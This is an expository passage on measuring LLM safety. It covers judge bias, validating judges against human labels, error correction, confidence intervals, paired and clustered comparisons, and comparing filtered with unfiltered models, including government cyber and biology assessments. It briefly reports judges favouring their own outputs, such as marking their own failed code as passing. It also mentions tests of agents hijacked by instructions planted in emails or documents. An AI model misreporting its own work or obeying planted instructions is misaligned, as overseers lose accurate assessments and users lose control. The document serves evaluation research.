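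Judges also favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports this bias even on yes-or-no questions that a program could check. On coding tasks, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. On an instruction-following benchmark, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective questions, it shifted scores by up to 10 points. Questions that count against a model when the answer is "yes" were especially vulnerable, and FORTRESS consists of such questions. Since the bias can extend to models from the same family, an evaluator of Nemotron models shouldn't use another Nemotron model as the judge.

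Judges' consistency also varies by subject. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same answers in several languages and wordings. The judges were more consistent about violence than about advice in regulated fields such as finance, where Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers unsafe and the others did not. Dev and colleagues found that extra spaces and blank lines usually affected judges' verdicts more than rewording did, although FORTRESS was an exception.

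A panel of judges reduces these problems. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a South Korean adaptation of FORTRESS, uses three judges from different developers, as the original does. But panels did not fully remove self-preference in tests by Pombal and colleagues, or the effect of apologies in tests by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant.

### Why evaluators use automated judges anyway

Evaluators use model judges mainly because human labeling costs much more. Souly and colleagues spent $2,500 to have five people label each of 1,361 answers, or about $1.84 per answer. At that price, 31,200 answers would cost about $57,000. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports prices between $0.25 and $4.16 per 1,000 verdicts for general-purpose judges, or about $8 to $130 for the same number of answers. Those judges compared pairs of ordinary answers, so safety verdicts may cost somewhat more or less, and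 a panel of three judges would raise the cost, but the total would still be far less than for human labeling. Speed matters as much when an evaluator has only two weeks with a model. Souly and colleagues could run a dozen kinds of adversarial prompt on all 313 of their requests and score the answers in about 15 minutes.

Automated judges can also be more consistent than people, who get tired and interpret rubrics differently. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, most judges gave nearly identical verdicts when they repeated the task, though three changed 3.1% to 5.7% of their verdicts. *GuidedBench* (2025) found that two experts agreed on 93.4% of 700 answers. Three language models agreed with one or other of the experts on 88.5% to 97.1%, so the best of them matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other.

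An open-weight judge also makes the scoring repeatable, whereas the company behind a closed judge can change or retire it. In Lushtaku and colleagues' tests, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B was the cheapest judge and tied for the best agreement with people, so using an open-weight judge need not make the scoring less accurate.

### Checking the judge against people

Suppose model A gives 1,600 answers to harmful requests, and the judge flags 160 as unsafe. A simple random sample of 200 answers might contain only a dozen unsafe ones, too few to estimate how many the judge misses. A stratified sample draws separately from the flagged and unflagged answers. The evaluator could take all 160 flagged answers and a random fifth of the other 1,440, for a total of 448.

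The people who label the sample should see the request, the answer and the rubric, but not the judge's verdict or the model's name. Two people should label each answer independently, and a third should settle disagreements. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* describes a smaller check, in which one person labelled 185 answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two without seeing the judge's labels. The sample deliberately included extra unsafe answers.

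For model A, the results might look like this:

| Judge's verdict | People say unsafe | People say safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, all 160 labelled | 85 | 75 |
| Not flagged, 288 labelled | 3 | 285 |
| Not flagged, scaled up to all 1,440 | 15 | 1,425 |

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge flags, here 85 out of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes, here 1,425 out of 1,500, or 95%. Without the scaling, the 448 labels would give a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 79%, because flagged answers are overrepresented in the sample. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has a related problem. It labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, so its many thousands of labels include none of the unsafe answers that judge missed.

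Overall agreement for model A is 94.4%, only slightly above the 93.8% that a judge would reach by passing every answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and here it is about 0.63. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a more extreme case when they checked one judge's safety verdicts across six languages. The verdicts on regulated advice matched 98.7% of the time, but a similar chance-corrected measure was only 0.09 because the judge gave nearly every answer the same label.

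A judge's misses matter more when the failure is severe. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, counted how often a judge rated a severe failure as minor or as no failure at all. Their smallest judge did so in 44% of cases and two larger ones in about 10%. They used GPT-5's verdicts as the reference rather than a person's, and GPT-5 gave inconsistent verdicts on about 4%. An evaluator who has human labels can use those as the reference instead.

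The evaluator then repeats the whole check for every model, and ideally for each reasoning mode. Both *A Coin Flip for Safety* and *MultiBreak* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. The judge that labels refusals of harmless requests needs a separate check, because its mistakes distort the over-refusal rate.

### Correcting the score for the judge's mistakes

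The rate that a judge reports includes the unsafe answers it caught and the safe answers it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges:

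true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 10% of model A's answers as unsafe, with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. A's true rate of unsafe answers is then (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.80 = 6.25%. Now suppose the judge flags 12% of model B's answers with the same sensitivity but a specificity of only 90%, perhaps because B explains its refusals at length. B's true rate is then (0.12 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.75, or about 2.7%.

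| Share of all answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| Flagged and unsafe | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Flagged but safe | 4.7% | 9.7% |
| Unsafe after correction | 6.25% | 2.7% |

Model B looked worse than A but is better, because most of its flagged answers were false alarms. An evaluator who checked the judge only on A and used A's figures for both models would have adjusted B's rate to 8.75%, making the error larger.

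Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of failure in real data, though on exam questions rather than safety tests. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions, but one judge's raw verdicts placed Gemma 3 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. Gautam and colleagues are more optimistic about comparisons, because a judge that is too harsh on every model shifts all the scores in the same direction, so much of the error cancels out. This works only if the judge is about equally harsh on each model, which the evaluator can't know without checking the judge on each model separately.

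Human labels on a representative sample already give an estimate of the true rate. For model A, scaling up the labels gives 100 unsafe answers out of 1,600, the same 6.25%. The formula is useful for extending the check to unlabelled answers, such as those from four more runs of the same model. For an updated checkpoint, the evaluator should label a new sample, because the model's style of answering may have changed.

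False alarms matter most when unsafe answers are rare, as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe, the judge with model A's error rates will flag 5.8% of them all. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 200 would give a model with no unsafe answers a rate of 0.5%, five times AILuminate's 0.1% limit for the top grade. For a fairly safe model, it therefore makes sense to spend much of the labelling budget on measuring specificity.

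The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. If B's specificity were 88% instead of 90%, its corrected rate would be zero, and at 92% it would be 5.2%. With only 100 labelled safe answers, chance could easily cause a two-point error in specificity, so the reversal in the example would need a much larger sample to be convincing. The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

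Fiedler got better results from another method, PPI++. It starts with the unsafe rate that people found in a random sample of one model's answers, then adjusts that rate based on the difference between the judge's unsafe rates on the sample and on the full run. The method gives a poor judge little weight, so the estimate then relies mostly on the human labels.

No correction helps if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor customer transactions, concludes that a near-zero rate from a judge with low sensitivity provides almost no information about the true rate. People then have to read a sample of the answers the judge passed.

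*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of a task, uses a judge known to flag too much. It presents the uncorrected estimate as the main result and the corrected one as a check on how much the judge's errors matter. This is a sensible default for safety benchmarks too. Readers can compare the raw rate with other published scores from the same judge, and use the corrected rate to see whether the ranking depends on the judge's mistakes. For each model, the report should give the judge's sensitivity and specificity and the number of human labels beside the two rates, so that readers can redo the calculation.

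## How much of a difference could be chance

With reasoning on, Lightning's FORTRESS risk score was 25.8 as released, 20.8 after the first stage of safety training and 15.3 after the last. Scale AI published these scores without error bars, so readers have to work out for themselves how much of each improvement could be chance.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

A different set of 500 prompts would have given a somewhat different score, even if the same people had written them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical pool and asks how well the score estimates the average over that pool. For FORTRESS, the pool can only be prompts that this red team might have written, not requests that real users send.

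The model's answers and the judge's verdicts also vary from run to run. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge at temperature 1.0 was 86% consistent with itself, while different judges agreed only 76% of the time. Repeating the scoring averages out random variation in a judge's verdicts but not a consistent bias.

| Source of uncertainty | More runs on the same prompts | More prompts |
|---|---|---|
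| Choice of prompts | No effect | Reduce it |
| Randomness in the model's answers | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Randomness in the judge's verdicts | Reduce it | Reduce it |
| Consistent bias in the judge | No effect | No effect |

Random variation in a judge's scores can matter when comparing models. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge score the same 200 answers per task ten times. The resulting error ranges were about as wide as the gaps between models ranked next to each other.

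Leaving the judge aside, Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (V_prompts + V_answers / K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers per prompt, V_prompts measures how much prompts differ in difficulty, and V_answers measures the randomness in the answers to a single prompt. If difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, V_prompts is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. Compared with one answer per prompt, two cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds. Safety tests may gain less. Larsen found that at most 28% of harmful prompts got different verdicts across runs, so most prompts have little randomness to average out.

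Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor way to reduce chance variation. In one of Miller's examples, it makes every prompt either always pass or always fail, which raises V_prompts from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is then no more precise than before, and further runs can't make the result more precise. Answers may also still vary at settings meant to keep them fixed, and *MARO* (2026) cites evidence that this variation can change rankings.

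### Intervals for the Nemotron scores

For yes-or-no verdicts, the standard error of a rate p on n independent prompts is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true rate. The standard error of the difference between two separately measured rates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

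A FORTRESS risk score averages partial scores between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no verdicts, but the formula still gives an upper bound. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, so if the average score is p, the average squared score is at most p. The variance is the average squared score minus p², so it is at most p − p², or p(1 − p). It equals this limit only if every answer scores exactly 0 or 1.

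With 500 prompts, the standard error is therefore at most 2.0 points for the score of 25.8 and 1.6 points for the score of 15.3. The standard error of the difference is then at most 2.53 points, and 1.96 times that is 5.0 points.

| Lightning's risk scores | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25.8 as released, 15.3 after all training | 10.5 | 5.5 to 15.5 |
| 25.8 as released, 20.8 after the first stage | 5.0 | −0.2 to 10.2 |
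| 20.8 after the first stage, 15.3 after all training | 5.5 | 0.7 to 10.3 |

The full course of training almost certainly lowered the score on prompts of this kind, while the first stage alone might have had no effect. This doesn't show that the later stages worked and the first didn't. The two improvements, 5.0 and 5.5 points, are practically the same, even though one interval includes zero and the other just misses it.

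The real intervals are probably narrower. When the maintainers of the British AI Security Institute's evaluation library reran part of Knight and colleagues' benchmark on GPT-4.1 mini, the model scored 58.5 on 132 prompts, with a standard error of 3.6. The formula above gives 4.3. If Lightning's scores were spread out in the same way, the interval for the first stage would be about 0.6 to 9.4, which excludes zero. Scale AI could settle this by publishing the score for each prompt.

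Over-refusal is a plain percentage, so the formula applies to it directly. The rise from 8.0% to 12.5% has an interval of 0.8 to 8.2 points. This interval is only approximate because 12.5% of 500 prompts is 62.5, so Scale AI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of prompts.

Scores for small categories are much less certain. In the rerun, GPT-4.1 mini scored 66.1 on the nine prompts about illegal weapons, with a standard error of 10.1. Knight and colleagues warn that their sample limits conclusions about niche risks.

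The usual formula also becomes unreliable for small samples. Miller recommends it for large sets of questions. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Position* that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Suppose a model gives two unsafe answers to the 37 FORTRESS prompts on chemical weapons, a rate of 5.4%. The usual interval runs from −1.9% to 12.7%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval, one of the methods that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 1.5% to 17.7%. Standard statistical software calculates it, so there is little reason to use another method for a small category.

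### Comparing models prompt by prompt

The intervals for Lightning are calculated as if the two scores in each pair came from different prompts, but both checkpoints presumably answered the same ones. A prompt that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the other, so comparing the results prompt by prompt removes much of the variation they share.

Imagine that the scores of 25.8 and 20.8 came from yes-or-no verdicts, with 129 unsafe answers before the first stage of training and 104 after it. The results might look like this:

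| | Unsafe after | Safe after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe before** | 90 | 39 | 129 |
| **Safe before** | 14 | 357 | 371 |
| **Total** | 104 | 396 | 500 |

The verdict stayed the same on 447 prompts. The whole difference comes from the other 53, of which 39 improved and 14 got worse. With b and c for these two counts, the standard error of the difference is:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

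Pairing gives a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of 2.2 to 7.8, compared with −0.2 to 10.2 without pairing. The five-point improvement is now clearly larger than chance would explain. Pairing helps more when the two models fail on the same prompts more often. If their failures were unrelated, only about 27 prompts would get unsafe responses from both models, and pairing would barely narrow the interval.

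An evaluator can use this calculation to check whether chance could explain a five-point gap between a compressed model and its original. With 500 prompts and unsafe rates like these, the gap is larger than chance would usually produce if the two models get the same verdict on more than about two thirds of the prompts. Smaller gaps take more prompts to detect. With the agreement shown in the table, Miller's sample-size formula gives about 900 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points.

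*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the benefit of pairing on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the paired standard error of a difference was about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. For Lightning's first stage, this rule of thumb would give an interval of about 1.2 to 8.8. Wang also found that averaging several answers per question helps more once the comparison is paired. On a coding test with 164 questions, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance without either technique, by 8 with pairing alone, and by 2 to 4 with both. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so safety benchmarks may behave differently.

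Two models with the same total can still fail on different prompts. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues ran eight safety benchmarks, with about 5,000 usable items, on up to 192 models (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). They found 41 pairs of models that a 40-item test could not tell apart on any benchmark. The models in these pairs still disagreed on a median of 1,052 items, even though 24 of the pairs were versions or sizes from a single developer. An evaluator should therefore publish the verdict on each prompt, or at least the four counts in a table like the one above.

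### Prompts from one template

All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Evaluators often break this assumption to save time, turning one request into ten by changing a detail such as the name of a chemical. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse most of the others, so ten versions give much less information than ten separate requests.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect with school mathematics problems. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. When the 100 problems came from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

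Statisticians call a group of related prompts a cluster. The design effect is the factor by which clustering raises the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Qiu found a ρ of 0.74 for the mathematics problems, so ten versions per template give a design effect of 7.7. The 100 problems are then equivalent to about 13 independent ones, and the interval should be 2.8 times as wide. When Qiu grouped programming tasks by the project they came from, ρ was only about 0.04. For safety prompts, ρ could be anywhere between these values, so an evaluator has to measure it.

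If there are many templates, the evaluator can calculate clustered standard errors from the results themselves. Miller found that these were up to three times as large as the ordinary ones on a reading test. Qiu's version of this approach still gave intervals that were too narrow when there were only ten templates. Estimating ρ from other data and widening the interval accordingly worked better. For an open-weight family, the evaluator can get such data before access begins by running the private prompts on the previous generation, although ρ can differ between models.

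Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Five runs of 500 prompts produce 2,500 answers, but using n = 2,500 in the formula would make the interval far too narrow. The evaluator should first average the five scores for each prompt, then calculate the standard error across the 500 averages.

### No unsafe answers in 500

If a model gives no unsafe answers, p is 0 and the usual formula gives a standard error of 0. The FORTRESS rerun has the same problem with refusals. Its table lists over-refusal on the nine illegal-weapons prompts as 0.0 ± 0.0, but nine prompts are too few to show that the model never refuses such requests.

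A better method is to calculate how high the true failure rate could be before a result with no failures became very unlikely. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly 3/n, known as the rule of three. Multiplying that limit by the number of requests gives an upper estimate of how many failures to expect. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends this calculation for estimating risk in actual use.

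| Prompts, all answered safely | Upper limit on the true rate | Unsafe answers in a million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28% | Up to 280,000 |
| 313 (StrongREJECT) | 0.95% | Up to 9,500 |
| 500 (public FORTRESS) | 0.6% | Up to 6,000 |
| 12,000 (official AILuminate test in one language) | 0.025% | Up to 250 |

"Such requests" means harmful requests like those in the benchmark, which are only a small part of what people ask. The limit also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge catches 85% of unsafe answers, the limit rises from 0.6% to 0.7%.

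A test run with no harmful answers is weak evidence that a model has no rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 has a 73.1% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and none of the eight suites the paper reviewed has that many.

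Repeating the same 500 prompts reduces the uncertainty only for those prompts. If all 2,500 answers from five runs are safe, the upper limit on the rate of unsafe answers to those prompts falls to 0.12%. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate how often a given prompt leads to a rare harmful answer. The method requires access to the weights, which open models provide, but it can't detect dangers in requests that nobody thought to include.

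### Many comparisons at once

A family with 12 configurations has 66 pairs, so comparing each pair in the three FORTRESS domains makes 198 comparisons. Even if there were no real differences, about ten of these would look significant at the usual 5% level, and an evaluator who reported only those ten would mislead readers.

Holm's method limits this risk. The evaluator calculates a p-value for each comparison, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real one, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With four comparisons, the smallest must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on. At the first failure, the evaluator stops and treats all the remaining differences as unproven. For Lightning, using the unpaired standard errors, the results are:

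| Comparison | p-value | Limit for the three risk comparisons | Limit if over-refusal is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, released against fully trained | 0.00003 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Over-refusal, released against fully trained | 0.019 | Not included | 0.017 |
| Risk, first stage against fully trained | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Risk, released against first stage | 0.061 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The first two of the three risk comparisons pass. If the evaluator adds over-refusal to the list, over-refusal narrowly fails and the benefit of the later stages no longer passes either, even though the risk scores haven't changed. The evaluator therefore has to decide which comparisons to include before seeing any scores. The overall reduction in risk passes with either list, and would pass even among 198 comparisons.

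In safety work, strict correction for multiple comparisons makes real dangers easier to miss. *PresenceBench* (2026) recorded six safety failures in 72 cases under one set of instructions and one in 72 under another. The p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after Holm's correction, so the paper treats the difference only as a hypothesis for further study. This is fair, but the interval for the difference ran from −0.6 to 15.7 percentage points, so the data don't show that the first set was as safe as the second.

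A reasonable compromise is to name a few main comparisons in advance, such as each compressed copy against its original, and apply Holm's method to those. Any other large gap is a reason to test again on new prompts, before release if the agreement allows time for a second round. A second benchmark isn't always an independent check. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 between models' results on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so a model that does badly on one will probably do badly on the other for the same reasons.

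The evaluator can also analyse a whole family's results together instead of running dozens of separate tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), recommends fitting an explicit statistical model to benchmark results. This model can estimate how difficult each prompt is and how much of the variation comes from each source.

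## Comparing one model with another

Suppose a closed model gives unsafe answers to 5 of 500 harmful requests, and an open-weight model gives unsafe answers to 50. The closed model looks ten times as safe. But the evaluator reached it through its maker's service, where a filter blocks dangerous answers, and ran the open-weight model on a server with no filter. The full breakdown might look like this:

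| | Unsafe answers from the model alone | Blocked by a filter | Unsafe answers that reach the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 60 (12%) | 55 | 5 (1%) |
| Open-weight model | 50 (10%) | No filter | 50 (10%) |

The closed model's weights behave slightly worse, but its users are much better protected. Filters can even produce a perfect score, as they did on AIR-BENCH Live, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. An evaluator has to decide whether to compare the weights or the services before calling either model safer.

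### What each comparison requires

Comparing weights shows which developer trained its model to behave better. Both models have to run without filters, and only the closed model's developer can turn its filters off, so this comparison needs that developer's cooperation. If one model gets safety instructions in a system prompt, the other should get them too. The remaining settings can be identical or follow each developer's advice, but the evaluator has to report which, because the choice can affect scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt format supplied by Z.ai, its Chinese developer.

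Comparing services shows what a customer will get. The evaluator sends requests through the product with its filters on. The harmless requests have to go through the filters too, because a filter that blocks weapons questions may also block chemistry homework. Every blocked request should count as a refusal.

Anyone with an account can compare hosted models, but many companies host the same open weights, each at its own endpoint (the address to which customers' software sends requests). Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compared 103 endpoints for six open-weight models with reference copies that the company ran itself. On tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, 24 endpoints scored lower than the reference copy by a statistically significant margin. Hosts compress the weights, limit the length of answers and sometimes introduce bugs.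 The index measures accuracy, so it doesn't show how many of those 24 also differ in which requests they refuse. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a safety score from one host applies to another.

A service can also change from week to week. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated runs of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless, on models from ten developers. Between early October and early November 2026, most scores hardly changed, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. An evaluator comparing two services should therefore test both in the same week and give the date of each score.

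The evaluator can also check whether a host is still running the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent 500 selected prompts to each of 16 endpoints and compared the answers with ones they had recorded earlier. They identified 13 of the 14 distinct models. This method compares behaviour, so it can't prove that the weights are identical, and a host could train a model to defeat the check.

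Publishing one score for the bare model and another for the model as part of a system would avoid much of the confusion in comparing models. MLCommons lists some models both ways in its AILuminate results and advises readers to use the grade for the configuration they will run.

### Two choices about filters

Artificial Analysis' new ranking, the Safety Index, deliberately mixes the two kinds of comparison. The company tests closed models through their makers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, to simulate "how a motivated actor could engage with each model" (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Someone who wants dangerous help has to get past a closed model's filters, but can run an open-weight model without any.

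This is a sensible way to estimate what such a person could get by prompting alone. It doesn't show which developer trained its model better, because filters may have affected the closed models' scores. It also overstates the risk for a business that would run the open-weight model behind a good filter, and it may understate the risk from determined attackers, who could retrain the model to remove its refusals. Artificial Analysis provides a separate chart for comparing open-weight models with each other, none of which had a filter.

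The British AI Security Institute and CAISI made the opposite choice when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026: they turned off the system-level safeguards of the US closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). They wanted to measure the most each model could do, and a filter that blocked a task would have made the model look incapable of it.

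Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5. These scores measure capability, so a higher score means the model could do more damage. Reading them as safety scores would reverse the ranking. The institutes report separately that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

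The joint assessment is preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so its overall cyber rating is based on the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone and has a wider error range than the others. Scores can also differ between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment but 21.4% in CAISI's own assessment earlier that month, and neither document explains the difference. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are therefore best compared using their scores from the joint assessment.

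### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July. It treated filters differently depending on what it was measuring:

| What CAISI measured | US closed models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Filters off | No filters added |
| Safeguards and security | Filters on, as the public gets them | No filters added |

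The safeguard and security tests compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8, GPT-5.5, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of plainly malicious hacking requests, and publicly known adversarial prompts often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten longer tasks that involved developing attacks step by step without an openly malicious purpose, and a benchmark with only plainly malicious requests would not have shown this.

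On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 gave full answers less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the US models. CAISI also tested whether an outsider could take over an agent by planting instructions in its emails, calendar or documents. No public attack of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2. It also seemed to resist longer than the other open-weight models when an automated system kept refining the attacks, though not as long as the US closed models.

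The US models had their filters on and GLM-5.2 had none, so the gap in the biology results doesn't show that Anthropic and OpenAI trained their models to refuse more reliably. CAISI already had versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters for its capability tests. Running the biology questions on those versions too would have shown how much of the gap came from the weights. CAISI's setup is still the right one for assessing what the public can do with each model.

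CAISI notes that it tested only prompting, so its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model whose refusals they can remove. It ran a compressed 8-bit copy of the model on its own servers because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It warns that tests through a hosting company might give different results. To rule out a faulty setup, it first reproduced two of Z.ai's published capability scores.

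The malicious hacking set has only 30 requests, so a single changed verdict moves the rate by 3.3 percentage points. CAISI also doesn't report how often each model refuses harmless requests. The US models may have refused more biology questions partly because they, or their filters, are stricter with everyone, including students. The safeguard prompts are private, so Z.ai can't rerun the test to check the results, even though anyone can download the model.

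### Inside the Safety Index

The Artificial Analysis index counts over-refusal. It launched on 1 December 2026 with 56 models and combines five tests. Four are the company's own versions of public benchmarks (FORTRESS, OR-Bench, Iris Safety and CyberSecEval), so its FORTRESS results may not match the scores on Scale AI's leaderboard. The company developed the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to measure whether a model's refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

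The index covers harms that almost everyone condemns and that Artificial Analysis considers to have no legitimate use. Its examples are offensive hacking, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A hacking request fits this description only if it makes a bad purpose clear, since security staff use many of the same techniques. CAISI therefore gave its malicious hacking requests an explicit unlawful purpose.

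Artificial Analysis left bias, manipulation and ideological preference out of the first version of its index because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. It plans to add these later, along with deception, flattery, profiling and other risks. These omissions make the first version easier to score, but a model could lead the index and still help an employer profile job candidates.

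Industry partners helped choose the harms in the index by identifying those that concerned them most. Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a taxonomy of business risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and another 24 organisations supported the work, including Scale AI, Gray Swan and Hugging Face. Several partners make models or sell safety services, though they have less room to influence a particular score because Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself. An evaluator who cites the index in a report on NVIDIA's Nemotron models should mention the company's role in the index.

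To get a model's score, Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers. It uses a "refusal-weighted mean", in which refusing harmful requests counts for more, because the harms are severe. In its simplest form, such a mean is:

score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × answer rate

Here w is the weight on refusing harmful requests. Changing it can reverse the order of two models, as these invented figures show:

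| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.75 | Score at w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 75% | 85.0 | 90.0 | 93.0 |
| Lenient | 85% | 95% | 90.0 | 87.5 | 86.0 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 50.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |

With equal weights, the lenient model scores five points higher than the strict one. They tie when refusal has a weight of two thirds, which makes one point of refusal worth two points of answering. At 0.75 the strict model leads, and at 0.9 even the useless model scores higher than the lenient one. A harmonic mean would give the useless model a score of zero, but the order of the other two could still depend on the weight.

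The correct weight depends on how bad each kind of failure is and how often each kind of request arrives, so no calculation can find it. Suppose a company's users send 1,000 harmful requests a month and 10,000 harmless ones that look similar. The strict model would give 50 unsafe answers and refuse 2,500 harmless requests, while the lenient one would give 150 and refuse 500. Choosing the strict model would prevent 100 unsafe answers but add 2,000 refusals of harmless requests, or 20 for each unsafe answer prevented. That is probably worth it if the harmful requests are about biological weapons, but much less clearly so if they are about petty fraud.

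Averaging tests equally is also a choice of weights. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ranks models on a Risk Index that averages six tests, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. That average treats a point on any of the six as equally important. Whoever publishes a combined score should also publish the separate rates and the weights, and recalculate the ranking with a few other weights. If two models change places when the weights change, the evaluator shouldn't call either one safer overall.

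### Size, reasoning and capability

Comparing models in the same open-weight family is easier, because the evaluator can run them all without filters. But the models may differ in several ways at once. A developer might compare its old small model with reasoning off to its new large model with reasoning on and credit the whole improvement to size. Suppose the unsafe-response rates are:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
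|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 35% |
| Large model | 34% | 18% |

The rate falls by 22 points from the top-left cell of the table to the bottom-right cell. The large model is 6 points better than the small one with reasoning off and 17 points better with reasoning on. The effect of size therefore depends on whether reasoning is on, and the evaluator should report all four rates.

General capability is harder to separate from safety. A capable model may recognise a disguised request that fools a weaker one. But when it does comply, its answer is more useful, so a scorer that looks for practical detail will mark it as more harmful. A weak model can get a good safety score just because its answers to harmful requests are useless. Greater capability can therefore raise or lower a safety score, which may be one reason the larger Llama 3.1 model did much better than the smaller one on FORTRESS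 while the Qwen3 models showed no steady pattern.

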